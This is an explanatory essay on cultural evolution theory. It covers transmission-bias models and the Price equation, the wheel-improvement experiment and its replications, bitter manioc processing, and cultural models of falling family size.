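# Cultural evolution as a model of how practices and values change without anyone intending it

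## What cultural evolution is and how practices spread

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what members of a population have learned from one another. The term also refers to the field that studies this change with methods from evolutionary biology. The field defines culture broadly, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes any information that people acquire socially, such as beliefs, attitudes, skills, languages and the rules of institutions. A cultural variant is a piece of this information that has alternatives in the same population. Examples include bowing and shaking hands as greetings, wanting two children or wanting five, and two ways of cooking the same root.

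The theory addresses how whole societies come to hold values and keep up practices that nobody chose for them. Value drift is slow change, from any cause, in a society's values and practices, where nobody chose the change as a whole. According to the cultural account, people decide whom to copy, what to keep and what to alter, mostly for private reasons, and these decisions together change the population's values and practices. A rival account is economic selection, in which a practice spreads because the firms that use it earn more, survive longer or grow faster.

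### Variation, transmission and selection

Biologists usually give three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, takes them from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The items in a population must vary, the variation must affect how much each item reproduces, and later items must resemble the earlier ones they descend from. None of these conditions mentions genes, so a potter's way of making handles meets them if other potters make handles differently, apprentices prefer some handles to others, and an apprentice's handle comes out much like the master's.

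Culture can evolve only if practices are transmitted, so that learners come to resemble those they learn from. Much of what looks like learning from others doesn't meet this condition. In *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, Walker interviewed the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose version of the theory is the most influential. Boyd described a macaque colony outside Zurich where crabapples fell just beyond the cage. One monkey learned to drag them in with a stick. The other monkeys became very interested in sticks, but none worked out how to use one. Since they hadn't learned the technique, they couldn't improve on it. Cumulative culture, in which one person's improvement becomes the next person's starting point, needs learners who can acquire the details of a technique.

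New variants arise when people miscopy, experiment, reason or bring habits from elsewhere. People often look for a solution to a particular problem, whereas genetic mutations almost always occur regardless of what the organism needs. *Model 2*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, simulates random error among 1,000 individuals who each have a 5 per cent chance per generation of switching to the other of two variants. A variant that starts with 10 per cent of the population climbs to about half and stays there. Random error keeps both variants in the population and can never by itself make either one universal.

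Anyone applying the theory to a real practice therefore has to find out where new variants of it come from, how people pass them on and why some last. They also have to ask whose interests the outcome serves, because the spread of a practice is not evidence that it is beneficial. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, complain that evolutionary social scientists have looked too hard for adaptations, when Darwin's theory was from the start just as much an account of flaws and waste.

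### Two inheritance systems

Darwin thought that words compete for survival, and the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a general Darwinian study of social change in 1965. Two later books supplied the mathematics. In one of them, published in 1981, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modeled the routes by which culture spreads. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, oblique transmission from other adults to the next generation, and horizontal transmission between peers. A habit can spread faster between peers because it doesn't have to wait a generation. The route also affects which habits can spread. If children learned only from their parents, a habit that led people to have fewer children would tend to die out with its holders. Such a habit can spread when people also learn from peers and other adults, which is how Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman explained the fall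 in Italian family size.

Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, added a catalogue of the forces that make a cultural variant more or less common, modelled each one, and linked cultural evolution to genetic evolution. Their theory is called dual inheritance theory because it treats genes and culture as two systems of inheritance that affect each other. Genetically inherited tastes affect culture by making people prefer some foods and stories to others. Culture also affects genes, as in societies with a long tradition of dairying, where the genes that let adults digest milk sugar are common.

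Genetic and cultural selection can also favour different traits. A teacher without children passes on no genes but may pass on ideas to many pupils, and Richerson and Boyd conclude that selection on culture could favour whatever wins people influential positions, even if it means they have fewer children. They explain that natural selection would have left humans open to this because learning from people other than their parents gives them access to many more good ideas, and over the long run that benefit could outweigh the harm done by bad ones.

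### The forces that change a variant's share

In the formulas below, A is the variant of interest and p is its share of the population, so p = 0.01 means that one person in a hundred has A. A force is a rule that turns p into p', the share after one more round of learning. The formulas are the simplest versions.

Guided variation is change that individuals make by their own learning or reasoning and then pass on. Suppose that in each round a fraction a of those who lack A work out for themselves that A is better, and that nobody moves the other way. Those who lack A make up 1 − p of the population, so

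p' = p + a(1 − p)

*Model 2* derives the same equation under the name of biased mutation. The rise is steepest at the start, when almost nobody has made the discovery, and slows as fewer people are left to make it. Population size hardly matters, because each person makes the discovery independently.

The next two forces are transmission biases. A transmission bias is any regular tendency to adopt some variants, or to learn from some people, more than chance would predict. Content bias, which Boyd and Richerson call direct bias, is a preference for a variant because of what it is: an easier word, a sharper tool, a story that sticks. Here nobody reasons their way to A alone. In *Model 3*, from the same tutorial, each person without A looks at one member of the population picked at random. That person has A with probability p, and if so the observer switches with probability B. Hence

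p' = p + Bp(1 − p)

Conformist transmission means adopting the majority variant with a probability greater than its share. The qualification is important. If 70 per cent of people do something and a newcomer has a 70 per cent chance of taking it up, that is plain random copying, and on average it changes nothing. A conformist's chance is higher than 70 per cent. *Model 5* follows Boyd and Richerson in letting each learner observe three people at random. If all three agree, the learner does as they do. If two of them have A, the learner adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one has it, with probability 1/3 − D/3. With D = 0 this is random copying, and with D = 1 the learner always joins the majority of the three. Weighting each case by the chance of meeting such a trio gives

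p' = p³ + p²(1 − p)(2 + D) + p(1 − p)²(1 − D)

which simplifies to

p' = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative below one half and positive above it, so the more common variant spreads at the expense of the rarer one, regardless of merit. With D = 1, a share of 70 per cent becomes 78 per cent in one round. A share of exactly one half stays the same, but any chance deviation from it, however small, tends to grow. When the tutorial runs this model repeatedly with 1,000 individuals and an even start, A becomes universal in some runs and extinct in others, while the average over all the runs stays near one half and does not reflect either outcome. Several laboratory experiments have found that people copy in this conformist way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, however, the philosopher Tim Lewens thinks the case for conformist bias is weaker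 than it first looks, both in theory and in evidence.

Set all three strengths to 0.1 and start each process with one person in a hundred:

| Rounds of learning | Guided variation (a = 0.1) | Content bias (B = 0.1) | Conformist transmission (D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 7 | 0.527 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 48 | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.00007 |

With guided variation, more than half of the population holds A after seven rounds, while content bias takes about 48 rounds to reach that point. With conformity, the share holding A falls towards zero, and in a town of ten thousand people the expected number who still hold it after 48 rounds is below one.

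The first round shows why guided variation and content bias differ. Guided variation adds 0.1 × 0.99, nearly ten percentage points. Content bias adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99, a hundredth as much, because only one observer in a hundred happens to look at somebody who has A. If p starts at 0, a tenth of the population has A after one round of guided variation, since people can work it out without ever having met it, but under content bias nobody ever gets it. A bias only affects how people choose among practices already present, so a population can go without a practice that every member would adopt on sight until someone invents it, imports it or stumbles on it by mistake.

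The two forces also produce different adoption curves. Under guided variation, adoption rises fast and then flattens, whereas content bias produces an S-curve, which is slow at first, fastest when half the population has adopted, and slow again as hold-outs become scarce. S-curves are common in the record of innovations, from hybrid seed corn to the adoption of postage stamps by 37 countries, and Joseph Henrich has used them to argue that biased copying drives most behavioural change. This inference is shaky because, as *Model 3* itself notes, several other processes also produce S-curves, sometimes including individual learning without copying. Houkes adds that technology forecasters have several families of models that fit the same curves, and usually too little data to choose between them.

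Another force is prestige or success bias, a tendency to copy people who are respected or successful. This makes sense because a novice can usually see who is doing well long before seeing why. But people also copy whatever else the successful person does, and *Model 4* notes that a person's success may have nothing to do with the traits that others copy. Fieldwork in Fiji by Henrich and James Broesch (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) found that a reputation for growing yams predicted whether people asked someone's advice about fishing. If people admire and imitate displays of status, the displays can also grow more and more elaborate, as mansions do.

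Natural selection on the people who carry a practice can make it more or less common, whatever learners prefer. Richerson and Boyd give the example of drinking and driving, which they suppose people learn from one another. Drivers who drink die more often, so fewer of them are left for others to copy. The habit becomes less common even if learners find it as attractive as before. The same logic applies to larger carriers such as groups. In cultural group selection, a variant spreads because groups that have it outlast other groups, outgrow them or are copied by them. Cultural selection is the general term for all cases in which some variants spread over others because people copy them more, or because their carriers persist and teach more.

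Random drift is change caused by chance in who copies whom. Suppose one of a village's ten adults knows a certain song, and ten children each learn from one adult picked at random. The chance that no child picks the singer is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the song may well vanish within a generation even though nobody disliked it. If there were ten thousand children and ten thousand adults, a thousand of whom knew the song, the chance would be practically zero.

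### The Price equation

Real changes mix these forces, and it helps to have a way of splitting an observed change into parts. The geneticist George Price published one in 1970. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to songs. Give each singer in one generation a number z for how complex their songs are, and let w be the number of learners in the next generation whom that singer influences. Let Δz be the difference between a learner's songs and those of the people the learner listened to. With a bar for an average, cov for covariance and E for expected value over the older singers,

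w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The left side is the change in average complexity, multiplied by the average number of learners per singer. The covariance on the right is the selection term, which is positive if singers of complex songs attract more learners. The remaining term, the transmission term, measures the effect of any systematic changes learners make to the songs they receive.

The selection and transmission terms can have opposite signs. For example, one singer has songs of complexity 10 and attracts three learners, while another has songs of complexity 6 and attracts one. The singers' average is 8. If the learners copied perfectly, their average would be 9, because the singer with the more complex songs has more pupils. But if each learner forgets some of the hard parts and ends up 2 points below the teacher, the learners sing at 8, 8, 8 and 4, an average of 7. Selection contributed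 +1 and transmission −2, so the songs became simpler on average even though most learners chose the more complex ones.

Nettle simulated this contest with 1,000 singers in each of 20 generations, giving each learner five singers to learn from. In one scenario, learners preferred simple songs and reproduced them without any overall bias. In another, they chose singers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they sought out the most complex singers but simplified the songs by more than enough to offset that preference. Average complexity followed almost the same course in all three. So we can't tell from a steady trend towards songs that suit human memory whether anybody preferred such songs, and learners may even have preferred the opposite.

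The equation also connects with the formulas for the forces. The selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly the trait affects the number of learners. For a variant that people either have or lack, the variance is p(1 − p), and with content bias the coefficient is B. Their product is exactly the amount that content bias adds in each round, and it is zero when everyone is alike. Guided variation belongs to the transmission term, which can be nonzero even when everyone is alike. In biology the transmission term is usually close to zero because DNA is copied accurately, whatever its content, but people seldom copy that way. Change in a consistent direction because learners reconstruct what they receive is called cultural attraction. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) treats cultural attraction and cultural selection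 as two separate dynamics.

Experiments can isolate the transmission term. In a transmission chain, one participant reproduces a story or a pattern from memory, the next reproduces that version, and so on. Everyone has one successor, which leaves no room for selection. According to Nettle, the material still changes quickly and in regular directions, and such chains have produced grammatical regularity and rhythms like those of real music. In an experiment with disgusting stories, Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas examined how people retold stories separately from which stories they chose to read, and found a bias towards disgust in both.

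The Price equation is true by definition and does not predict the next generation. Applying it to culture also requires counting who influenced whom. This is reasonable for the sounds of a native language, which children acquire early and mostly keep, but much less so for political opinions. When two colleagues revise a theory by exchanging drafts, each is both source and learner, and Nettle argues that neither then has a definite cultural fitness, the number of learners that w is meant to record. Cultural "inheritance" is therefore an idealisation. Boyd and Richerson's classic models assume that a person acquires each trait from others once and afterwards changes it only on their own. The formulas work best where this is roughly true.

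### Three senses of "independent of intentions"

The common claim that cultural evolution produces results nobody intended can mean at least three things. A practice may fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

A practice can develop without anyone intending it in the sense that nobody understands why it works. Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Communities that depend on it make it safe through long routines of leaching and toasting. The bitterness disappears before the poison does, and the illness comes long after the meal, so a cook can hardly learn what the later steps are for. A cook who dropped them would save hours and notice nothing wrong. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives manioc as a case in which people have to keep up a practice that their own intelligence would lead them to abandon.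 In the model's terms, guided variation would make the food less safe here, and faithful copying protects the children who eat it. Each cook still acts on purpose, intending to make a meal and to make it properly.

"Without anyone intending it" can also mean that nobody aims at the population-level result. People may understand their own choices and still have no view about where those choices lead when thousands of others make them too. The learners in Nettle's third scenario want to sing like the virtuosos, but their generation leaves behind simpler music. Richerson and Boyd make the general point that each person's choice has only a small effect on a tradition, but these effects accumulate as the tradition passes through many minds.

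The boldest meaning is that the result would survive a change in what individuals want. Ignorance of the outcome does not establish this. If a practice spreads by content bias alone, and people come to dislike it, then B changes sign and the practice retreats. Conformity makes a difference. Suppose an old practice is universal, and everyone comes to prefer a new one with a strength of B = 0.1, but people also lean towards the majority with D = 0.2. If the two effects simply add, the new practice changes in each round by

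p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)]

and this is negative until p passes one quarter. A few pioneers who take up what everyone privately prefers will lose ground, and the old practice persists against the wishes of the whole population. With B larger than D the pioneers would win from any starting point. Whether a result can outlast people's wishes thus depends on the strength of the forces, and someone has to estimate that strength case by case.

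People remain part of the explanation in all of these senses. The old practice in that example persists because people repeatedly choose to do what most others do, and it would lose its protection if they stopped. Richerson and Boyd call people "active agents" with respect to culture, in contrast to their passive receipt of genes. The letters a, B and D measure people's choices. Even people of fairly modest intelligence can, as a population inventing and selecting over many generations, produce things that no single genius could have designed. Paper clips and dinner forks reached their current forms through a series of worse versions.

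People also set up institutions, such as research universities and political parties, to steer cultural change. In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) think that steering is possible but hard, and that even great leaders tend to have modest effects. Gandhi, for example, could not persuade Hindus to reform the caste system. A leader's intentions are one force among several, and their effect depends on what millions of other people decide to copy.

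### The objection that the theory only redescribes learning

Everybody knows that people learn from others and that some ideas catch on, so it is fair to ask what mathematical models of cultural evolution add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1991 that social scientists want to know why people come to prefer one idea to another, and a model that takes the preference as given and calculates how far the idea will spread doesn't explain this. The objection is especially damaging to memetics, the theory that ideas are replicators like genes. The claim that "fitter" ideas spread is uninformative until somebody explains what makes an idea fit, and that explanation will come from ordinary psychology or history.

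Sober himself said the models would be useful if people are bad at working out in their heads what many individual choices add up to. Richerson and Boyd reply that people are bad at this, and describe how often their own models have contradicted their intuitions.

Henrich and Boyd showed in 2002 that a tradition can accumulate improvements even if each learner gets a good deal wrong, provided learners are conformists. Suppose mistakes have reduced a universal practice to 90 per cent of the population. With D = 1 in the formula for conformist transmission, one round of learning brings it back to 97 per cent, because a learner who copies the majority of three people seldom finds two who have made the mistake. This result, like those about Nettle's virtuosos and the preferred practice that cannot get started, follows from simple premises, but few people would guess it from the premises alone.

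It is harder to settle whether such results improve the explanation of particular events. Henrich's best-known attempt concerns Tasmania, whose people lost much of their technology after the island separated from the Australian mainland. In his model, skills decline with each generation because learning is imperfect, and a small population has too few exceptional learners to make up for the loss. The model does not assume that Tasmanians differed from anyone else in ability. Houkes regards it as a real alternative to earlier explanations but lists objections to it. Critics have pointed to small populations that maintain complex tools, and others have found that population size matters less under more realistic assumptions. Houkes has a lower opinion of Henrich's model of the S-shaped spread of technologies, because much of it brings to anthropology what innovation researchers had known for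 decades.

The redescription objection therefore holds against only some uses of the theory. A model is useful when it changes what an investigator would otherwise have concluded. To do that for a real episode, it needs some estimate of how strong the different forces were, and such estimates are rare. Richerson and Boyd admit that the strengths of the forces in concrete cases are "scarcely known", and that they mostly had to choose illustrations in which a single force was arguably dominant.

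## A wheel that improved without being understood

Researchers in a laboratory can control exactly what passes from one person to the next, which makes it easier to see what drives a change. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published a laboratory experiment with university students in Lille that tested whether a device can improve over several "generations" of users who don't understand why it works.

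The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The students could set a weight at any of 12 positions on each of its four spokes, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. They chose the positions on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights, and the screen then showed how fast the wheel had rolled.

Two properties determine the wheel's speed. The first is its moment of inertia, which is its resistance to a change in its spin. Inertia is lower when the weights sit close to the axle, and a wheel with low inertia speeds up more easily. The second is the position of its centre of mass. A wheel that is heavier towards the top and the downhill side gets a better start. Moving a weight outwards to raise the centre of mass also increases the inertia, so the best wheels are a compromise between the two.

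### Faster wheels and flat test scores

Derex and colleagues arranged the students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and everyone except the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they reached. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's first two wheels. On the last trial, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students 145.7. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed a little over 70 per cent of the gap in four handovers.

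After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth students 4.47. Guessing among the three possible answers ("wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference") would have averaged about 3.3, so the students understood something from the start but apparently learned nothing more as the wheels improved. However, the change per generation could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, so scores could have risen by as much as a full point over the whole chain.

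The wheel improved through guided variation. Each student had exactly one successor, as in any transmission chain, so the whole gain belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection took place only within each session, when a student tried several settings and stayed near the better ones.

No student worked alone for 25 trials, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from passing the wheel on and how much from the extra attempts. Interviewed for Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Boyd pointed to an earlier experiment with Derex that compared people with and without social information. The participants built virtual totem poles, which required tools that made other tools. Boyd said that the more complicated the task was, the more people benefited from learning from others.

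### What inherited theories did

In a second treatment, with another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast, and the next student could read it. The wheels' speed rose at about the same rate as in the first treatment, though it should have risen more if understanding drives improvement. Understanding again barely changed, but the last students in these chains scored slightly higher than those who had inherited no theory.

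Most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 18 received a theory that mentioned neither inertia nor the centre of mass, 15 received one about inertia only, 17 one about the centre of mass only, and 6 one that covered both. A partial theory narrowed what its reader tried. Students who had read that the weights should sit near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and they did better on the test questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who had read about the centre of mass built lopsided wheels and had the opposite results.

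The narrower range of trials probably explains this better than the words themselves do. Among the students who received no theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass. The wheel had only two properties to learn about, so the gain in understanding one roughly offset the loss in understanding the other. Derex and colleagues expect the net effect to be worse for something like a bow, where a theory about one property could keep its user from noticing many others.

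### Bitter manioc

Henrich's example of bitter manioc (cassava) is the standard case of this phenomenon outside the laboratory. Wooding and Peña (2024) explain in *Cassava* that the plant's cells contain linamarin and linamarase, which react to release cyanide when the cells are crushed. Amazonian cooks shred the roots, which makes the reaction happen in the open air instead of the stomach. They then repeatedly rinse and squeeze the pulp before drying or cooking it. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of the day on this work. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages in their processing and found that it fell at each one.

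It is well documented that the cooks do this without knowing the chemistry. People who process manioc explain it by saying "this is our culture", according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*. But people who have never heard of cyanide may still know a good deal about what the work achieves. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that anyone can notice the effects of the steps up to and including boiling, which remove the bitterness and stop the food from making people violently ill.

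Henrich's argument for blind copying therefore depends on the last step, in which the cook leaves the mash to stand for a few days. This removes a residue that could cause goitre or nerve damage over the years. When Mercier and Morin asked Dufour whether the wait made any difference to the bread, Dufour replied that it improves fermentation, which gives the bread a better texture and a taste more like sourdough, and that Tukanoans strongly prefer it that way. In Henrich's account, a cook could drop the last steps and notice nothing wrong, but Dufour's reply implies that the bread would be worse. The wait also takes little effort. Mercier and Morin concede that conformity might have produced the preference, if people first ate the bread because everyone else did and only later came to like it.

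The choice of plants is similar. Wilson and Dufour (2002) report in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* that the Tukanoans grow mainly high-cyanide manioc although they have access to safer kinds. The more toxic kinds yield more, but Wilson and Dufour (2017) report in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* that women choose a variety mainly for the food they want to make from it. Wilson and Dufour suspect that earlier growers did care about yield, and bred it so high that their descendants no longer have to. In Peru, Wooding and Peña found more than 70 varieties, some of which need laborious shredding and rinsing while others can be cooked without it. Growers with so many varieties know which roots are dangerous, even if they can't explain why.

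People can also know that a step is necessary without knowing what it prevents. A reader's comment on the post by Mercier and Morin quotes the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of a poisoning, because nobody skipped the processing. The tradition protected them until they had a strong reason to break it. The harvest failed, and the government paid record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

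### Whether improvement needs reasoning

The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin told Scientific American that the students in Lille did not explore at random, but avoided placements that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. Derex and colleagues agree. Most of the wheels had their centre of mass either in the middle or towards the top and the downhill side, and the researchers believe that the students' intuitions about placement sped up the improvement. They couldn't tell whether these intuitions came from schooling, experience with similar objects or an inborn sense of physics.

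François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, disputes the flat test scores. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak observes that "no difference" was never the right answer in the Lille test. A student who assumed the three answers were equally common would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points. Osiurak's team built its own copy of the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed. Osiurak attributes this to technical reasoning, an ability to reason about physical objects that need not involve words.

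A third team, in Gothenburg, ran 18 chains of five people and used the ten pairs from Lille without the "no difference" option (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). People's scores on the pairs were unrelated to the speed of their wheels. But the researchers also graded each written theory from 0 to 4, and the grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. People whose theories earned higher grades also built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

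These replications weaken the claim that the students in Lille learned nothing, but they don't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Faster wheels could instead have improved understanding, since anyone who inherits a fast wheel can describe what it looks like. In Gothenburg people could also copy a good theory from the person before them, in which case the theories improved by cultural transmission just as the wheels did.

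Derex and Boyd had already narrowed their claim in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, a reply to an earlier article by Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud. They write that they never denied reasoning a role, and argued only that a technology can improve without a matching rise in its users' understanding. They add that experimental tasks are unrealistically easy to work out. Even a person who could design an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskins would also need warm clothes and harpoons, and nobody has the time to invent all of them alone.

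The two sides also don't share a definition of what they disagree about. Heyes complains in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that defenders of technical reasoning have not settled whether it is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning applied to physical things. Defenders of copying define it by its result, matching behaviour, and leave open what happens in the copier's head. A student who sees a fast wheel, guesses why it is fast and builds something close to it could count as evidence for either side.

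The wheel was unfamiliar to its users and didn't matter to them, and field evidence avoids some of these problems. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows, and boys as young as three begin to imitate bow making. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). One question was whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the string sat further from the inside of the bow. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones, so decades of practice had not taught them the rest. Harris concluded that complete causal understanding is unnecessary, but that some parts of the technology probably do depend on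 causal understanding.

### Practices that people make and choose on purpose

A wider objection is that people's purposes explain the outcome even though people often lack a full explanation of their tools. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, Singh argues that people keep the practices that seem to them to serve their goals, which makes culture look more and more effective over time. Singh calls this process subjective selection. The students in Lille read the speed off a screen, so the wheels that seemed fast were fast. People who use a healing ritual have no such measure of whether it works, and Singh argues that the same process gives magic and ritual their convincing forms.

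Subjective selection fits the last step in preparing manioc well. People wait because they prefer the bread it makes, and the wait also removes the cyanide. A deliberate choice can produce a benefit nobody intended, but that benefit depends on the taste behind the choice. If Tukanoans came to prefer unfermented bread, they would lose the protection without meaning to.

Singh's account also raises the question of where goals come from. *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (Singh, 2025) applies the idea to complex traditions that societies reliably develop in similar forms. A published reply, *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, objects that people also learn their goals from one another. This matters for value drift, in which the goals themselves change. The wheel experiment can't show where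 goals come from, because the researchers set the goal and paid participants to pursue it.

Liane Gabora rejects the comparison with natural selection altogether. *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change* (Gabora 2013) starts from the fact that organisms don't pass on most of the changes they acquire during their lives. A tattooed animal has offspring without tattoos. Selection among inherited differences can slowly shape a species because these faster changes disappear with each generation. In culture, acquired changes can be passed on. Once someone has thought of putting a handle on a cup, later cups can have handles too. People rework ideas as they think and put them into their own words, and Gabora argues that this deliberate change outweighs any effect of selection. Gabora instead proposes communal exchange, a looser process of sharing and modification that may also describe the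 earliest forms of life.

Gabora is wrong to say that dual inheritance theory leaves no room for what people work out for themselves, because the theory includes this as guided variation. The claim about relative size is more serious, and the wheel experiment fits it fairly well, since all the improvement came from changes that students made and passed on. Tim Lewens takes a middle position in *Cultural Selection* (2024). He argues that cultural selection isn't necessary to explain why practices become well adapted, and that good explanations can combine it with cultural attraction.

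To show what selection adds, an experiment has to give some people more influence than others. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, did this with a fishing game played online by 1,093 people, divided into 12 separate "microcultures" of six generations each. Players chose baits, saw which fish they caught and left written advice. The researchers were more likely to pass on advice from players who had chosen the right bait more often. Players could not tell who had chosen well, because the game gave them no reliable information about the value of a fish, and nobody told them that the advice they read had been selected.

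In half of the microcultures, each bait kept catching the same fish, and by the last generation 95.5 per cent of messages named a bait while only 23.6 per cent named a fish. In the other half, the pairings of bait and fish changed every generation, and 78.7 per cent of the final messages named a fish. Selection had changed whether the advice told players what to do or what to aim for. The players' own reasoning partly counteracted this. Where the pairings kept changing, about 80 per cent of the final messages still mentioned a bait, usually to explain which fish it caught, and that explanation was often out of date by the time the next player read it. Players got better at choosing baits over the generations only where the pairings stayed the same.

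### What the students intended

The wheel experiment supports "independent of intentions" in one of its three senses, that people can improve a practice even if they don't fully understand why it works. After the replications in Lyon and Gothenburg, "don't fully understand" is a safer description than "have no idea".

The experiment does not support the claim that nobody aimed at the overall result. Every student wanted a faster wheel, knew about the chain and had a financial stake in the next student's success. The fishing game is a better example, since none of its players set out to change the kind of advice their group passed on.

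Derex and colleagues also did not test whether the wheels would still get faster if the students had a different goal. If they had paid the students for slow wheels, the same process of trying designs, keeping some and passing them on would presumably have made the wheels slower, and the students might have understood why no better.

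## Falling family size: a practice that spread against reproduction

Over the past two centuries, people's aims for their families have changed in ways that left them with fewer descendants, whereas the students in Lille were told what to aim for by the researchers. In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall, the population grows, and birth rates fall some time later. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, counts this among the most striking cultural convergences in history, because people of very different religions, languages and economies increasingly have about two children or fewer.

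Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman examined the fall in family size in Italy, where women went from having about five children on average to about two. Natural selection is an unlikely explanation. Parents can sometimes leave more grandchildren by raising a few strong children instead of many weak ones, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Italian women could surely have raised more than two to healthy adulthood. The practice of having small families must therefore have spread even though it lowered reproductive success.

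### How much copying a small family needs

Suppose half of all couples want two children and half want five, every couple gets its wish, and every child grows up to want what its parents wanted. The small-family preference then falls from half of the population to

2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent

in one generation. After a second generation it is down to 14 per cent, and after a third to 6.

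When the preference for small families is rare, nearly everyone has five children, so births alone reduce its share from p to about 0.4p. To maintain its original share, enough children of large families must adopt the preference to make up the missing 0.6p. In a population of constant size, that means 0.6 new carriers from outside the family for each existing carrier, and more than 0.6 if the preference is to spread. If the population grows as fast as five-child families allow, each small-family couple needs three converts just to maintain that share.

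Small families can spread in this way only if children learn from people other than their parents, but that alone is not enough. Suppose a share p of adults have small families, and this would fall to 0.4p in the next generation if every child copied their parents. If a fraction h of children instead copy an adult picked at random, the next share is 0.4p(1 − h) + hp, which is below p unless h = 1. Random copying slows the decline but can't reverse it, so learners must also favour either the small family or the kind of people who have one.

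The more people the children of large families know, the less strongly they need to favour small families for that preference to spread. If each child gets to know one random adult outside the family, the child has to adopt the small-family preference more than 60 per cent of the time when that adult holds it. With ten such adults, about 6 per cent for each is enough. (Both figures assume that the children of small families keep their parents' preference.) Schools, cities and offices can therefore help small families to spread just by giving people more acquaintances.

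When people tend to copy the majority, a rare preference becomes rarer still, in addition to what it loses through births. Under this conformist transmission, its share falls in each round to about 1 − D times its previous value, where D is the strength of conformity. If learners always join the majority of three people they observe, a share of 1 per cent drops to 0.03 per cent, because very few learners observe a group in which at least two people prefer small families. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman concluded that women must have been ready to adopt the small-family preference when only a small part of their circle held it. Colleran describes a later model by Jeremy Kendal, Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman in which the preference can similarly spread, even against strong natural selection, provided that people learn a lot from their peers and conform little.

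Conformity can keep small families common once nearly everyone has them. If 95 per cent of people prefer small families, births cut that share to 88 per cent, and full conformity (D = 1) then raises it to 96. If 90 per cent prefer them, births cut the share to 78 per cent and conformity raises it only to 88, so the preference becomes less common. Copying the majority might therefore help explain why small families last, but it can't explain how they began to spread.

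### Prestige and late parenthood

Boyd and Richerson think family size fell because the people whom others copy began to have fewer children. In Walker's interview, Richerson traced this to careers becoming open to people on merit. Once education leads to posts such as teacher, army officer or government official, people who study for a long time and start their families late are more likely to get them. Boyd gave the example of a village in Fiji, where the most respected man used to be the one who grew the best yams. Now it is the teacher or the policeman, who earns a salary and had to finish high school and learn English to get the job. Richerson thinks that people copy all the habits that seem to bring success, and have small families as a by-product.

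This can work even if parents influence children more than teachers do, according to Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*. What matters is that competition for prestigious posts selects for small families more strongly than births select for large ones. For illustration, let half of all adults prefer small families, and let parents supply 60 per cent of a child's influences and teachers 40 per cent. Births reduce the parents' contribution to 29 per cent. If 90 per cent of teachers prefer small families, because those who didn't mostly never became teachers, the share in the next generation is

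0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.53

The preference for small families spreads even though no child finds small families attractive in themselves. With the same weights, when the preference is rare, it spreads only if it is more than 1.9 times as common among teachers as among adults in general.

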